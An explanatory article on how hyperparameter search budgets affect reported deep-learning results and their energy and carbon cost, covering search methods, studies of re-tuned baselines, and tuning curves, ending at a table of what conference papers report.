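# Hyperparameter search budgets in deep learning: their effect on reported results, and their energy and carbon cost

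## Hyperparameters, search budgets and how energy is counted

A deep-learning model is a neural network with many internal values, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well on a set of examples. Before training starts, researchers must choose other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of the step taken at each update and the number of layers in the network. They can rarely work out the best values in advance, so they usually train the model many times with different values and keep the version that scores best.

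This search affects how far a reader can trust a published comparison. A team that can run more attempts will tend to report a better score, and which of two methods it finds better may depend on how many attempts each one got. The search also uses electricity, in some projects several times as much as the final training run, which produces the released model. Researchers have documented the effect on scores mostly since 2017 and have estimated the carbon emissions since 2019.

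### One trial, and how the winner is picked

*What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the standard examples of hyperparameters: the learning rate (the size of each step), the batch size (how many examples go into each update), the numbers of layers and units, and settings such as weight decay and dropout that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. A trial is one training run with one set of these values.

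The O'Reilly chapter *Hyperparameter Tuning* describes the search as one optimization wrapped around another. The inner one finds the network's weights, and the outer one finds the hyperparameters under which the inner one does best. The inner optimization has a formula for the network's error, so calculus can show which way to move each weight. The outer one normally has no such formula, so to find out how good a learning rate is, a researcher has to train a network with it and look at the result.

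Judging the result takes data that the training did not use, so researchers split what they have into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, write the procedure as

$$\hat\lambda = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\lambda \in \{\lambda^{(1)},\dots,\lambda^{(S)}\}} \Psi(\lambda)$$

where each $\lambda^{(i)}$ is one trial's hyperparameters, $S$ is the number of trials and $\Psi(\lambda)$ is the average error on the validation set after training with $\lambda$. The team then runs the winner on the test set and reports that score. It does not report the validation score because a winner out of many is partly a lucky one, and its validation score includes the luck.

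Chance can also decide which trial wins. Several of Bergstra and Bengio's data sets had 2,000 validation images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points at 90% accuracy. Two trials half a point apart are therefore nearly tied, and a slightly different validation set could have changed which network was selected. Most papers just take the top trial, but Bergstra and Bengio averaged the test scores of all trials, weighting each by the probability that it was really the best.

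A fair comparison of two methods takes more than one search. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, sorts hyperparameters by their role in the experiment. In a test of whether a deeper network does better, depth is the "scientific" hyperparameter. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter because its best value generally depends on the architecture, so a fair comparison tunes it separately for each depth. Hyperparameters held constant are "fixed", and the conclusions may not hold at other values of them. Each additional nuisance hyperparameter requires more trials, and with too few trials a method can lose because its search was unlucky. A method can also lose because of its search space, the ranges from which the trials draw their values. The guide advises suspicion when the best trial lies near the edge of a range, since a better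 value may lie just beyond it.

A method's tuning budget is the amount of hyperparameter search it gets. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) count the budget in trials and note that trials are usually easy to convert to GPU-hours (one graphics processor in use for one hour) or dollars. The expected best validation score rises with the budget, and a tuning curve plots that score against the budget.

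### Choosing which settings to try

Grid search is the simplest systematic method. The researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and runs every combination. Five values for each of four hyperparameters make 625 trials, and a fifth hyperparameter raises that to 3,125. Random search draws each trial's values at random from a set range for each hyperparameter, and the researcher stops when the budget runs out.

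Bergstra and Bengio gave a simple reason why random search should be better than grid search. Suppose there are two hyperparameters, only one of which affects the score much, and a budget of nine trials. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of the one that matters, three times each, while nine random trials test nine. The grid's waste grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters that don't matter, whereas random search is as efficient as if it had searched only the ones that do.

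Their experiments fit this account. They tuned small neural networks on eight image-classification data sets for which earlier researchers had tuned networks using grids averaging 100 trials. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat those grids. When they enlarged the search space from seven hyperparameters to nine, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than it had in the smaller space. They then fitted a statistical model to the trials and found that between one and four of the seven hyperparameters drove the score. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied between data sets, so nobody could have chosen the right small grid in advance. Even a grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 trials.

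These experiments used one-layer networks on small images. A harder test, on an older kind of deep network with 32 hyperparameters, compared random search with an expert's mixture of manual and grid search. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one. The underlying idea has since gained theoretical support. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) proves that, under regularity conditions, the best scores from a random search follow a particular distribution, and that one of the distribution's parameters is the effective number of hyperparameters. Researchers can therefore estimate that number from the search's scores.

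How many random trials are enough? Suppose the aim is to land somewhere in the best 5% of the search space. One trial misses that region with probability 0.95, and $n$ independent trials all miss it with probability $0.95^n$. For 60 trials the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$$

The common advice to run 60 trials comes from this calculation. The formula does not include the number of hyperparameters, which makes the rule look more powerful than it is. The best 5% of a badly chosen space may contain nothing good. The good region may also be much smaller than 5% of the space. If two hyperparameters both have to fall in the best tenth of their ranges, the target is 1% of the space, so 60 trials have only a 45% chance of hitting it, and a 95% chance takes 299 trials. A hyperparameter that doesn't affect the result does not shrink the target, which is Bergstra and Bengio's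 point.

Purely random points leave gaps and clumps. Quasi-random sequences spread the points more evenly. In Bergstra and Bengio's simulations, one such sequence, the Sobol sequence, beat random draws by a few percentage points. Google recommends quasi-random search for the exploratory phase of tuning.

Adaptive methods use the results so far to choose the next trial. The best-known is Bayesian optimization, which fits a fast statistical model that predicts the validation score from the hyperparameters, picks a next trial that balances promising regions against unexplored ones, trains the network, and refits. How much this improves on random search is disputed. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) bases the claim in its title on a competition in which entrants' programs tuned standard machine-learning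 models on problems hidden from them. Jamieson, who was promoting a rival method in *Hyperband*, also found two Bayesian methods ahead of random search on 117 data sets, but by so little that random search with twice the time beat both. These findings are compatible, since a method can win reliably by a small margin. Adaptive search is also harder to spread over many machines, because each trial waits on earlier ones, and Card and colleagues consider it generally less reproducible than grid or random search.

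Manual search, in which a researcher chooses each trial after looking at the last result, has been ranked the least reproducible method because different people make different decisions. Grid and random search are still widely used because they are simple, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026).

### Stopping poor trials early

All of these methods decide which hyperparameters to try. Another way to save compute is to stop trials that are going badly. Successive halving starts many trials, trains each one briefly, discards the worst, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example schedule that keeps the best third of trials at each round, for a small image-recognition network.

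| Round | Settings in the running | Epochs for each | Epochs in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The schedule takes 405 epochs in total, or fewer if the surviving settings resume from where they stopped. That is as many epochs as five full runs, while training all 81 settings for the full 81 epochs would take 6,561.

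The schedule above works only if early results predict late ones. They usually do, at least roughly, but Jamieson points out that a small learning rate makes slow progress at first and may still give the best result in the end. The schedule would probably drop it after one epoch. Hyperband reduces this risk by running five versions of the schedule, from the aggressive one in the table to one that trains five settings for the full 81 epochs, which is ordinary random search. Together, the five versions try 128 settings with as much training as 21 full runs. In Li and colleagues' test with this small network, the second most aggressive version did best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to know beforehand which version to choose.

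On three harder image data sets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, though on one of them a Bayesian method with its own early stopping did better. *DEHB* (2021) points out that Hyperband draws its settings at random, without using the results of earlier ones, so over a long search it can do worse than Bayesian optimization.

### From trials to carbon

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, a paper urging researchers to value efficiency alongside accuracy, put the cost of a result into one line:

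$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

$R$ is the result, $E$ the cost of processing one example, $D$ the size of the training set, and $H$ the number of hyperparameter experiments. Doubling $E$, $D$ or $H$ doubles the cost. Schwartz and colleagues call the formula a simplification because it leaves out the number of epochs and treats every trial as equally expensive, although a trial with a bigger network costs more. Early stopping makes the cost of trials differ even more, so although the schedule in the table has 81 trials, $H$ should be about 5 in the formula.

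Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) observe in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that papers usually report $E \cdot D$, which covers a single training run, and leave out $H$. This omits most of the total whenever the search was large. Schwartz and colleagues cite a Google project that trained more than 12,800 networks while searching for a good architecture.

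Turning compute into emissions takes four factors:

$$\text{CO}_2\text{e} = \text{GPU energy} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{PUE} \times \text{carbon intensity}$$

CO2e, carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. GPU energy is the power the GPUs draw multiplied by the time they run. Server overhead is the energy used by other equipment in the computer room, such as CPUs, storage and network switches. PUE, power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Carbon intensity is the CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity supplied.

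The 2025 paper left out server overhead, so it described its figures as a lower bound. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) applied a factor of 1.74 to include this overhead. The factor comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which multiplied 1.53 for the other parts inside each server by 1.14 for equipment outside the servers. They ran their training in Texas, where the data centre reported a PUE of 1.2 and the local utility reported a carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh.

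Suppose a team runs 24 trials there, each using eight GPUs for ten hours, and each GPU draws 0.6 kW, roughly what an Nvidia H100 draws under heavy load.

- GPU time: 24 × 8 × 10 = 1,920 GPU-hours
- GPU energy: 1,920 × 0.6 = 1,152 kWh
- With server overhead and PUE: 1,152 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 2,400 kWh
- Emissions: 2,400 × 0.332 ≈ 800 kg, or 0.8 tonnes of CO2e

A paper that reported only the winning run would put the figures at 100 kWh and 33 kg.

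The answer depends on the assumed overheads and power draw. Without the server overhead it falls to about 0.46 tonnes. With the overhead of 1.82 that Epoch AI uses for clusters of H100 servers, it is 0.84 tonnes. The PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for large AI data centres at peak load would raise the original figure to 0.93 tonnes. The assumed 0.6 kW may be the largest source of uncertainty. Morrison, Na and colleagues logged power several times a second and found that it varied between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum during training, so multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed wattage can be well off.

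Manufacturing the chips adds embodied emissions. Spread over a four-year working life, these come to about 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, or 25 kg for this search. This estimate is rough because GPU makers do not publish the underlying data.

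## 2017 to 2021: older methods match newer ones once well tuned

Most deep-learning papers argue for a new method with a table that compares its score on a public benchmark with the scores of several older methods, the baselines. If the new method scores highest, the authors conclude that its design is better. This follows only if the baselines score close to the best they can. From 2017, several groups tested whether they did by tuning them properly.

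### Language models

One of the earliest of these studies examined language models, which predict the next word of a text. The usual baseline was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Papers had reported better scores for two newer designs: the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, an architecture that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

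In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave all three designs the same number of weights, either 10 million or 24 million. They tuned each design with Google Vizier, a Bayesian optimization service, which chose the learning rate, the weight decay, several kinds of dropout and the share of weights used to represent words. Vizier took about 1,500 trials on one four-layer LSTM. Melis and colleagues estimated that an equivalent grid search would take nearly 8,000 trials, but they seem to have calculated 6^5 instead of 5^6. Five values for each of six hyperparameters would require 15,625 trials.

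The scores below are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about each next word, so lower is better. The published scores are for models with 24 to 28 million weights, and the re-tuned scores are for models with 24 million. Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 are standard collections of text.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, re-tuned | Wikitext-2, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
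| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

After tuning, the LSTM moved from last place to first. With only 10 million weights, it reached a perplexity of 59.6 on Penn Treebank (lower is better), compared with 62.4 for a published NAS model with 54 million. Melis and colleagues retrained their best settings from different random starting points and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was statistically robust, so the LSTM's 2.8-point lead over NAS is real but small.

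On Melis and colleagues' third data set, Enwik8, where the model predicts characters instead of words, the LSTM only tied with the recurrent highway network (RHN). Neither matched the best published RHN result, probably because Melis and colleagues had enough compute for only about a tenth as many epochs as the RHN's inventors had used.

### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, most of which changed the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GANs and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a different kind of image generator, on four image data sets.

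They gave nearly all the GANs the same architecture and ran 100 random trials per model on each data set, drawing from wide ranges. They then retrained each winner 50 times with different random starting points and averaged the results, leaving out outliers. The score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, again with lower scores better. The whole study took 6.85 GPU-years, or about 60,000 GPU-hours. These are the results for five of the eight models:

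| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS GAN (2014 original) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of any variant consistently outperforming the original. This seems to slightly overrate the original, since WGAN has a better average on all four data sets, narrowly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but by a wide margin on the other two. Still, the ranking depends heavily on the data set, with WGAN GP far ahead on CelebA and nearly last on MNIST.

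Lucic and colleagues resampled their 100 trials to estimate the best score each model would reach with fewer. A worse GAN with a large budget could beat a better GAN with a small one, and when every budget was small, they could not reliably tell which models were better. Using the settings recommended by each GAN's inventors did not solve the problem, because those settings often performed well below the best ones a search could find. Lucic and colleagues also warned that a larger architecture or harder images might reveal bigger differences between the models.

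### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect the most reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied four algorithms often used as baselines (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on simulated robots. They started from default settings and changed one thing at a time, rather than running a full search. They ran each version with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Their results therefore show how much a baseline's score can vary, but not which algorithm is best when fully tuned.

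Scores changed a great deal with the network's design. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal learns to run, PPO scored 2,201 when its decision-making network had two layers of 64 units and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Changing the smaller network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, raised the score from 2,201 to 2,971.

The choice of software mattered too. Henderson and colleagues ran DDPG from three public codebases with the same hyperparameters and got scores of 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. A new method that scored 2,000 would have beaten the lowest of these by about a quarter but reached less than half of the highest. If a paper called its baseline only "DDPG", readers could not tell which comparison it had made. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already attributed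 differences in the scores that papers reported for the same TRPO and DDPG baselines to unreported hyperparameters.

Later work traced particular advances to settings and implementation. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study of more than 250,000 experiments, cites a finding that code-level details explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), SimPLe's inventors reported that it beat an older algorithm, Rainbow, on a test that allows only limited practice at Atari games, but another group then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

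### Domain generalisation

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources so that it performs well on a source left out of training. A network might learn to recognise objects in photographs and sketches, then be tested on cartoons. Researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms for this. The baseline is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the sources and minimises the average error.

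Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, used seven image data sets to compare standard training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) with eight algorithms designed for domain generalization. They tuned each algorithm with a 20-trial random search for every held-out domain. To reduce the effect of lucky searches, they repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, training a total of 45,900 networks. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ERM, 67.2% for the best specialized algorithm and 65.5% for the worst.

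Their ERM also beat the best published results on four data sets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. This result is a less clean test of tuning, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that a bigger network and stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) had also helped. They said that some competing methods might improve on ERM if given the same advantages. The equal-budget comparison also has a weakness, since twenty trials is a small budget and ERM has fewer hyperparameters to cover than algorithms that add something to it.

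The method of selecting hyperparameters affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. In this problem, researchers have no validation data from the test source. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected hyperparameters using held-out data from the training sources, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy. When they judged each setting by its accuracy on a training source it had not seen, ERM fell to 63.8%. When they selected on data from the test source, which they did not consider a valid benchmark method, it rose to 68.9%. Most of this 5-point spread comes from one artificial data set, but if a paper doesn't explain how it selected its hyperparameters, the selection method could easily have affected its results by more than the difference it reports between methods.

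### How extra trials turn into a better method

Authors spend months developing their own method, in effect tuning it on most days. They are likely to run the baseline near the end, with a short search, or to copy its settings from an earlier paper. Any gain from the extra tuning then looks like a gain from the new idea.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in an idealised case. Suppose two methods are equally good, so that every trial of either one is a draw from the same distribution of scores. The new method gets 100 trials and the baseline gets 10. The best of the 110 trials is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that it belongs to the new method is

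$$\frac{100}{100 + 10} \approx 0.91$$

The new method scores higher nine times in ten without being any better. Budgets in published work are usually smaller than this. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) cites earlier work showing that most experiments at top conferences use fewer than 50 trials, with hyperparameters picked by hand. With 40 trials against 10, the new method would still score higher four times in five. The size of its lead depends on how widely the scores vary, and the GAN and reinforcement-learning results above show that they can vary enormously.

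When Melis and colleagues re-tuned both models on Penn Treebank, the LSTM improved by 10.7 points but the RHN by only 3.2. They could not rule out that their setup happened to favour LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it extensively, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development". NAS also improved less than the LSTM, and its inventors had already run a grid search.

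Copying settings from another data set can weaken a baseline just as much. Melis and colleagues tuned a one-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank, then trained it on Wikitext-2 with the same settings and got a perplexity of 76.3. A new search on Wikitext-2 reduced this to 65.9 (lower is better). Both data sets are small collections of English text, and earlier papers had often reused settings from one on the other. A researcher acting in good faith can therefore end up with a weak baseline even by running it exactly as its inventors described.

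### The skill of the person tuning

The number of trials does not reflect the skill of the person choosing them. To test the effect of skill, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, asked 31 people at Delft University of Technology to tune the same small image-recognition network for up to two hours. Everyone had the same data, GPU type and random seed, and could adjust 15 hyperparameters. The researchers did not name the network or data set, so participants could not look up good settings. The participants tried 463 combinations, about 15 each. The researchers then retrained each person's final choice ten times and measured its accuracy on a test set.

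The rank correlation between months of deep-learning experience and final accuracy was 0.60, with a p-value of 0.0004 given in *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, 2019), the master's thesis behind the paper. More experienced people also needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. Most of them started from the default values of the optional hyperparameters and adjusted from there, while beginners changed those values straight away and often said they were guessing.

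Anand and colleagues also report that beginners, intermediates and experts all differed significantly from one another. They tested this with Levene's test, which compares the spread of the groups' scores, not their averages, so the main evidence that experience raises accuracy is the correlation.

For published research, the gap between beginners and experts matters less than the gap among experts, since most authors have some experience. Anand and colleagues found that two experts' results could differ by as much as 5 percentage points. That is larger than the gaps between most of the domain-generalisation algorithms, although the tasks are not comparable. The 5 points is a rough figure, because the experiment had only 11 experts, one network, one data set and 500 test images. Anand and colleagues recommended that researchers put as much effort into tuning baselines as into tuning their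 own method, and that they publish their final settings.

Research on recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to watch or buy, also found that experience with a method matters. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) argues that grid search does not replace this experience, because the grid may leave out important values or even important hyperparameters. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021) tuned iALS, a recommender more than ten years old, by hand. This worked much better than off-the-shelf automated search, and the tuned iALS beat the published results of every other method on at least half of the evaluation metrics. Giving two methods the same number of trials therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison if the team knows one much better than the other.

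### Gains that survive re-tuning

Re-tuning does not make all methods equal. In the GAN study, the VAE had the same 100 trials as the other methods and still came last on all four data sets. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) tested a language-modelling technique that keeps adjusting a model's weights to the text it has just processed. The technique improved both an ordinary LSTM and the AWD-LSTM, a carefully regularised version that already scored 57.3 on Penn Treebank. The gain on the AWD-LSTM makes the technique much more convincing than a gain on a weak baseline alone would.

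In domain generalisation, whether a special algorithm beat ordinary training (ERM) could depend on which data was used to select hyperparameters. One such algorithm, invariant risk minimization, tries to ignore features whose relation to the label changes between sources. On Colored MNIST, an artificial data set where colour is such a feature, it reached 70.2% accuracy against ERM's 58.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected its hyperparameters with data from the test source. When they used data from the training sources instead, both reached about 52%. Finding the settings that gave invariant risk minimization its advantage required data from the test source.

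Later comparisons have had mixed results. *ERM++* (2023) reports that further tuning of ordinary training (ERM) beat both earlier ERM results and all recent special algorithms on the same benchmark. It counts techniques such as averaging the weights during training as hyperparameters, though it is debatable whether these are tuning or a new method. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a new algorithm that ranks first or second on the realistic data sets, with 20 settings for every method. However, it chose among those settings using data distributed like the test source, so the result does not show that the algorithm would win under normal conditions. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) still describes the field's results as highly sensitive to how researchers evaluate them.

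Researchers can tell whether a particular improvement is real only by tuning the baseline on the same data set, with a search budget comparable to the new method's. A high score is not enough, and neither is these studies' general finding that older methods can match newer ones once well tuned.

### Weak baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find under-tuned baselines. The clearest recent case involves The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations for testing networks that predict how fluids, plasmas and other systems evolve. Its creators trained several networks with little or no tuning, limited each run to 12 hours, and published the scores, which they described as examples. Other researchers then used those scores as benchmarks to beat.

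Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, tried tens of settings per data set for one of these networks, the Tucker-factorized Fourier Neural Operator, under the same 12-hour limit. It beat both published versions of this type of network on 15 of 17 tasks, even though it received only one past state of the system as input and the original baselines had received up to four. The error fell by a factor of more than ten on several tasks and at least 75 on one, but only slightly on others.

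Pincha and colleagues ran each chosen setting only once, so the small differences may be noise. They also did not tune the competing convolutional networks, and they caution against concluding from their results that one architecture is better than another. Seven of the 17 runs were still improving when they reached the time limit. On one data set, extending the limit to 36 hours cut the error by a further factor of 4.7.

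Some authors now catch the problem in their own work. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes an early version of its experiments in which the proposed method gained 41 percentage points on three audio data sets. The gain disappeared when the authors added XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and tuned it with 50 trials. The proposed method was not tuned for each data set, so the apparent gain came from a weak original baseline and not from extra trials.

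Poor reporting often makes such problems hard to spot. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for learning from databases of linked tables, found only one deep-learning baseline with a public tuning procedure. The others had either an undisclosed procedure or no tuning.

In research on large language models, a baseline can also look weak because of how researchers test it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The replicators did not find the improvements, and reported that the papers had significantly understated how well the models did before the reinforcement learning.

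The widest recent check covers deep learning in the natural sciences. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals and asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic AI model, to write a baseline for each. The baselines could not use pretrained networks or GPUs, and each could run for at most 30 minutes. The typical baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning result in 12 of the 36 studies. Across all the tasks, the median baseline closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published model.

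"Simple" is used loosely here, because 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library. Ellington and colleagues also could not always reconstruct a study's task exactly. The baselines did much worse on six tasks, where they recovered less than half of the gap. All six involved raw sequences or molecular structures instead of ready-made tables of features.

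## 2019 to 2023: performance plotted against the search budget

Re-tuning a baseline can expose an unfair comparison, but it requires a second search. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues proposed a safeguard that takes less compute, in which every paper publishes a tuning curve. For each budget $n$, from one trial up to the number the team ran, the curve shows the expected validation performance, which is the best validation score that a search of $n$ trials would find on average.

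Plotting performance against the search budget needs no extra training, because the team has already run the trials. Papers normally report only the best score and omit the others, which show how hard the best score was to reach.

### Deriving the estimate

Suppose a team has run $B$ trials of random search and wants to know how well it would have done with only $n$. It could run many separate searches of $n$ trials each and average their best scores, but that would take too much compute. Because the trials are independent draws from the same distribution of scores, the team can estimate that distribution from the one search it has already run. It can then use the distribution to estimate the expected best score of $n$ trials.

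Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a single trial scores $v$ or less. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if every one of them is, and because the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{best of } n \le v) = F(v)^n$$

The probability that the best score is exactly $v$ is the probability that it is at most $v$ minus the probability that it is below $v$. Writing $F(v^-)$ for the probability that one trial scores strictly less than $v$, this is $F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n$. The expected best score is then each possible score times its probability, added up:

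$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big(F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big)$$

Nobody knows $F$ exactly, so Dodge and colleagues replace it with the fraction of the $B$ trials that scored $v$ or less.

Take four trials that scored 70, 72, 75 and 80. The estimated values of $F$ are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1. For a budget of two trials, squaring them gives 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 16/16, and the differences between neighbours are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The estimate is

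$$\frac{70 \cdot 1 + 72 \cdot 3 + 75 \cdot 5 + 80 \cdot 7}{16} \approx 76.3$$

Another way to answer the same question is to average the best scores over pairs of different trials. Four trials form six such pairs, whose best scores are 72, 75, 80, 75, 80 and 80, an average of 77.0. The formula gives a lower estimate because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. This happens in four of the 16 ordered ways to draw two scores, and those four average only 74.3. The gap between the two answers widens as $n$ approaches the number of trials.

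| Budget $n$ | Dodge and colleagues' formula | Average over all subsets of $n$ trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 80.0 |

At $n = 4$ there is only one subset, so the subset average is the best score observed. The formula gives 78.2 because four draws with replacement miss the score of 80 about a third of the time.

Drawing with repeats was already common practice. Lucic and colleagues bootstrapped their GAN trials by drawing $n$ of the recorded scores at random with repeats, noting the best, and averaging the best scores over many such draws. The formula gives the exact value that this average approaches, so it removes the error from resampling a finite number of times, but not the error from having only $B$ trials.

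### Which method wins at which budget

Dodge and colleagues first tried the curve on a comparison whose outcome was already known. They tested logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) on sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, with 50 random trials for each method. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about 10 trials, and the CNN had the higher one for larger budgets. A team that wanted 39.5% accuracy from the CNN should expect to need 16 trials.

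The best scores after 50 trials were 40.5% for the CNN and 39.8% for logistic regression, a gap smaller than the sampling error of a validation set of about 1,100 sentences. The difference in running time may be more useful, but counting the budget in trials hides it. A logistic regression trial took 1.6 seconds on a CPU and a CNN trial took 39 seconds on a GPU, so ten CNN trials take about as long as 250 of logistic regression.

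They next measured the budget in time. The task was to label review sentences as positive or negative, and the question was how to represent the words. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers. ELMo, a pretrained language model, gives a word different numbers depending on the sentence around it. A researcher can leave ELMo frozen or fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on the new task.

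| Word representation | Average time per trial | Best validation accuracy in 50 trials | Budget at which it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 27 minutes | 87.6% | under 2 hours |
| ELMo, frozen | 1.9 hours | 91.4% | about 6 hours to 1 day |
| ELMo, fine-tuned | 4.5 hours | 92.2% | larger budgets, such as 10 days |

An earlier study had concluded that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it. Dodge and colleagues found the same for budgets of up to about a day, but found fine-tuning better with a budget of ten days. In two hours a team can run four trials with GloVe but only one with frozen ELMo, and it cannot finish one fine-tuning run. The budgets at which one method overtakes another are approximate, partly because the fine-tuning trials ran on a faster model of GPU than the others. On equal hardware, fine-tuning would need a somewhat larger budget to overtake frozen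 ELMo.

The curve also shows how large a search is needed to reach a published score. The creators of SciTail, a data set for testing whether one sentence follows from another, had compared three existing methods with their new one, DGEM, and reported that DGEM was best. Dodge and colleagues ran 100 random trials of each method. The simplest baseline, which counts overlapping words, needed two trials to match its published score in expectation, while DGEM needed 20. With all 100 trials, all four methods did substantially better than their published scores, and their order changed. The best validation accuracies were 82.8% and 82.7% for two of the older neural methods and 81.2% for both DGEM and the word-overlap baseline. Dodge and colleagues had to guess the search spaces because the original paper did not give them, and they acknowledged that other choices could have raised or lowered the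 scores.

Dodge and colleagues' other example was BiDAF, a widely used question-answering network. Its expected score matched the published one after 55 random trials, which they put at about 18 days on one GPU (nearer 20 at the average training time they list). The original paper mentioned no such search, and they suspected its settings came from a mixture of intuition and extensive tuning. Experience may have reduced the number of trials needed, so the figure is better understood as the GPU time somebody without that experience would need to get BiDAF working equally well on a new data set.

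These examples led them to a rule for interpreting comparisons with unequal search budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, since more tuning could only help it, but if the other method wins, the reader cannot tell whether the method or its larger budget was responsible. Melis and colleagues' LSTM was tuned with about 1,500 trials. A new method that beat it with 50 trials would be a convincing improvement, but one that lost to it with 50 trials might only have needed more tuning.

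### What papers left out

To apply the rule, a reader has to know the budgets. Dodge and colleagues randomly chose 50 papers with modelling experiments from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on natural language processing, and checked each against a list of what they thought a paper should report.

| Item | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| How the data was split | 92% |
| Best hyperparameter values | 74% |
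| Code | 30% |
| Validation scores | 24% |
| Computing hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| How the search chose its trials | 14% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search space | 8% |

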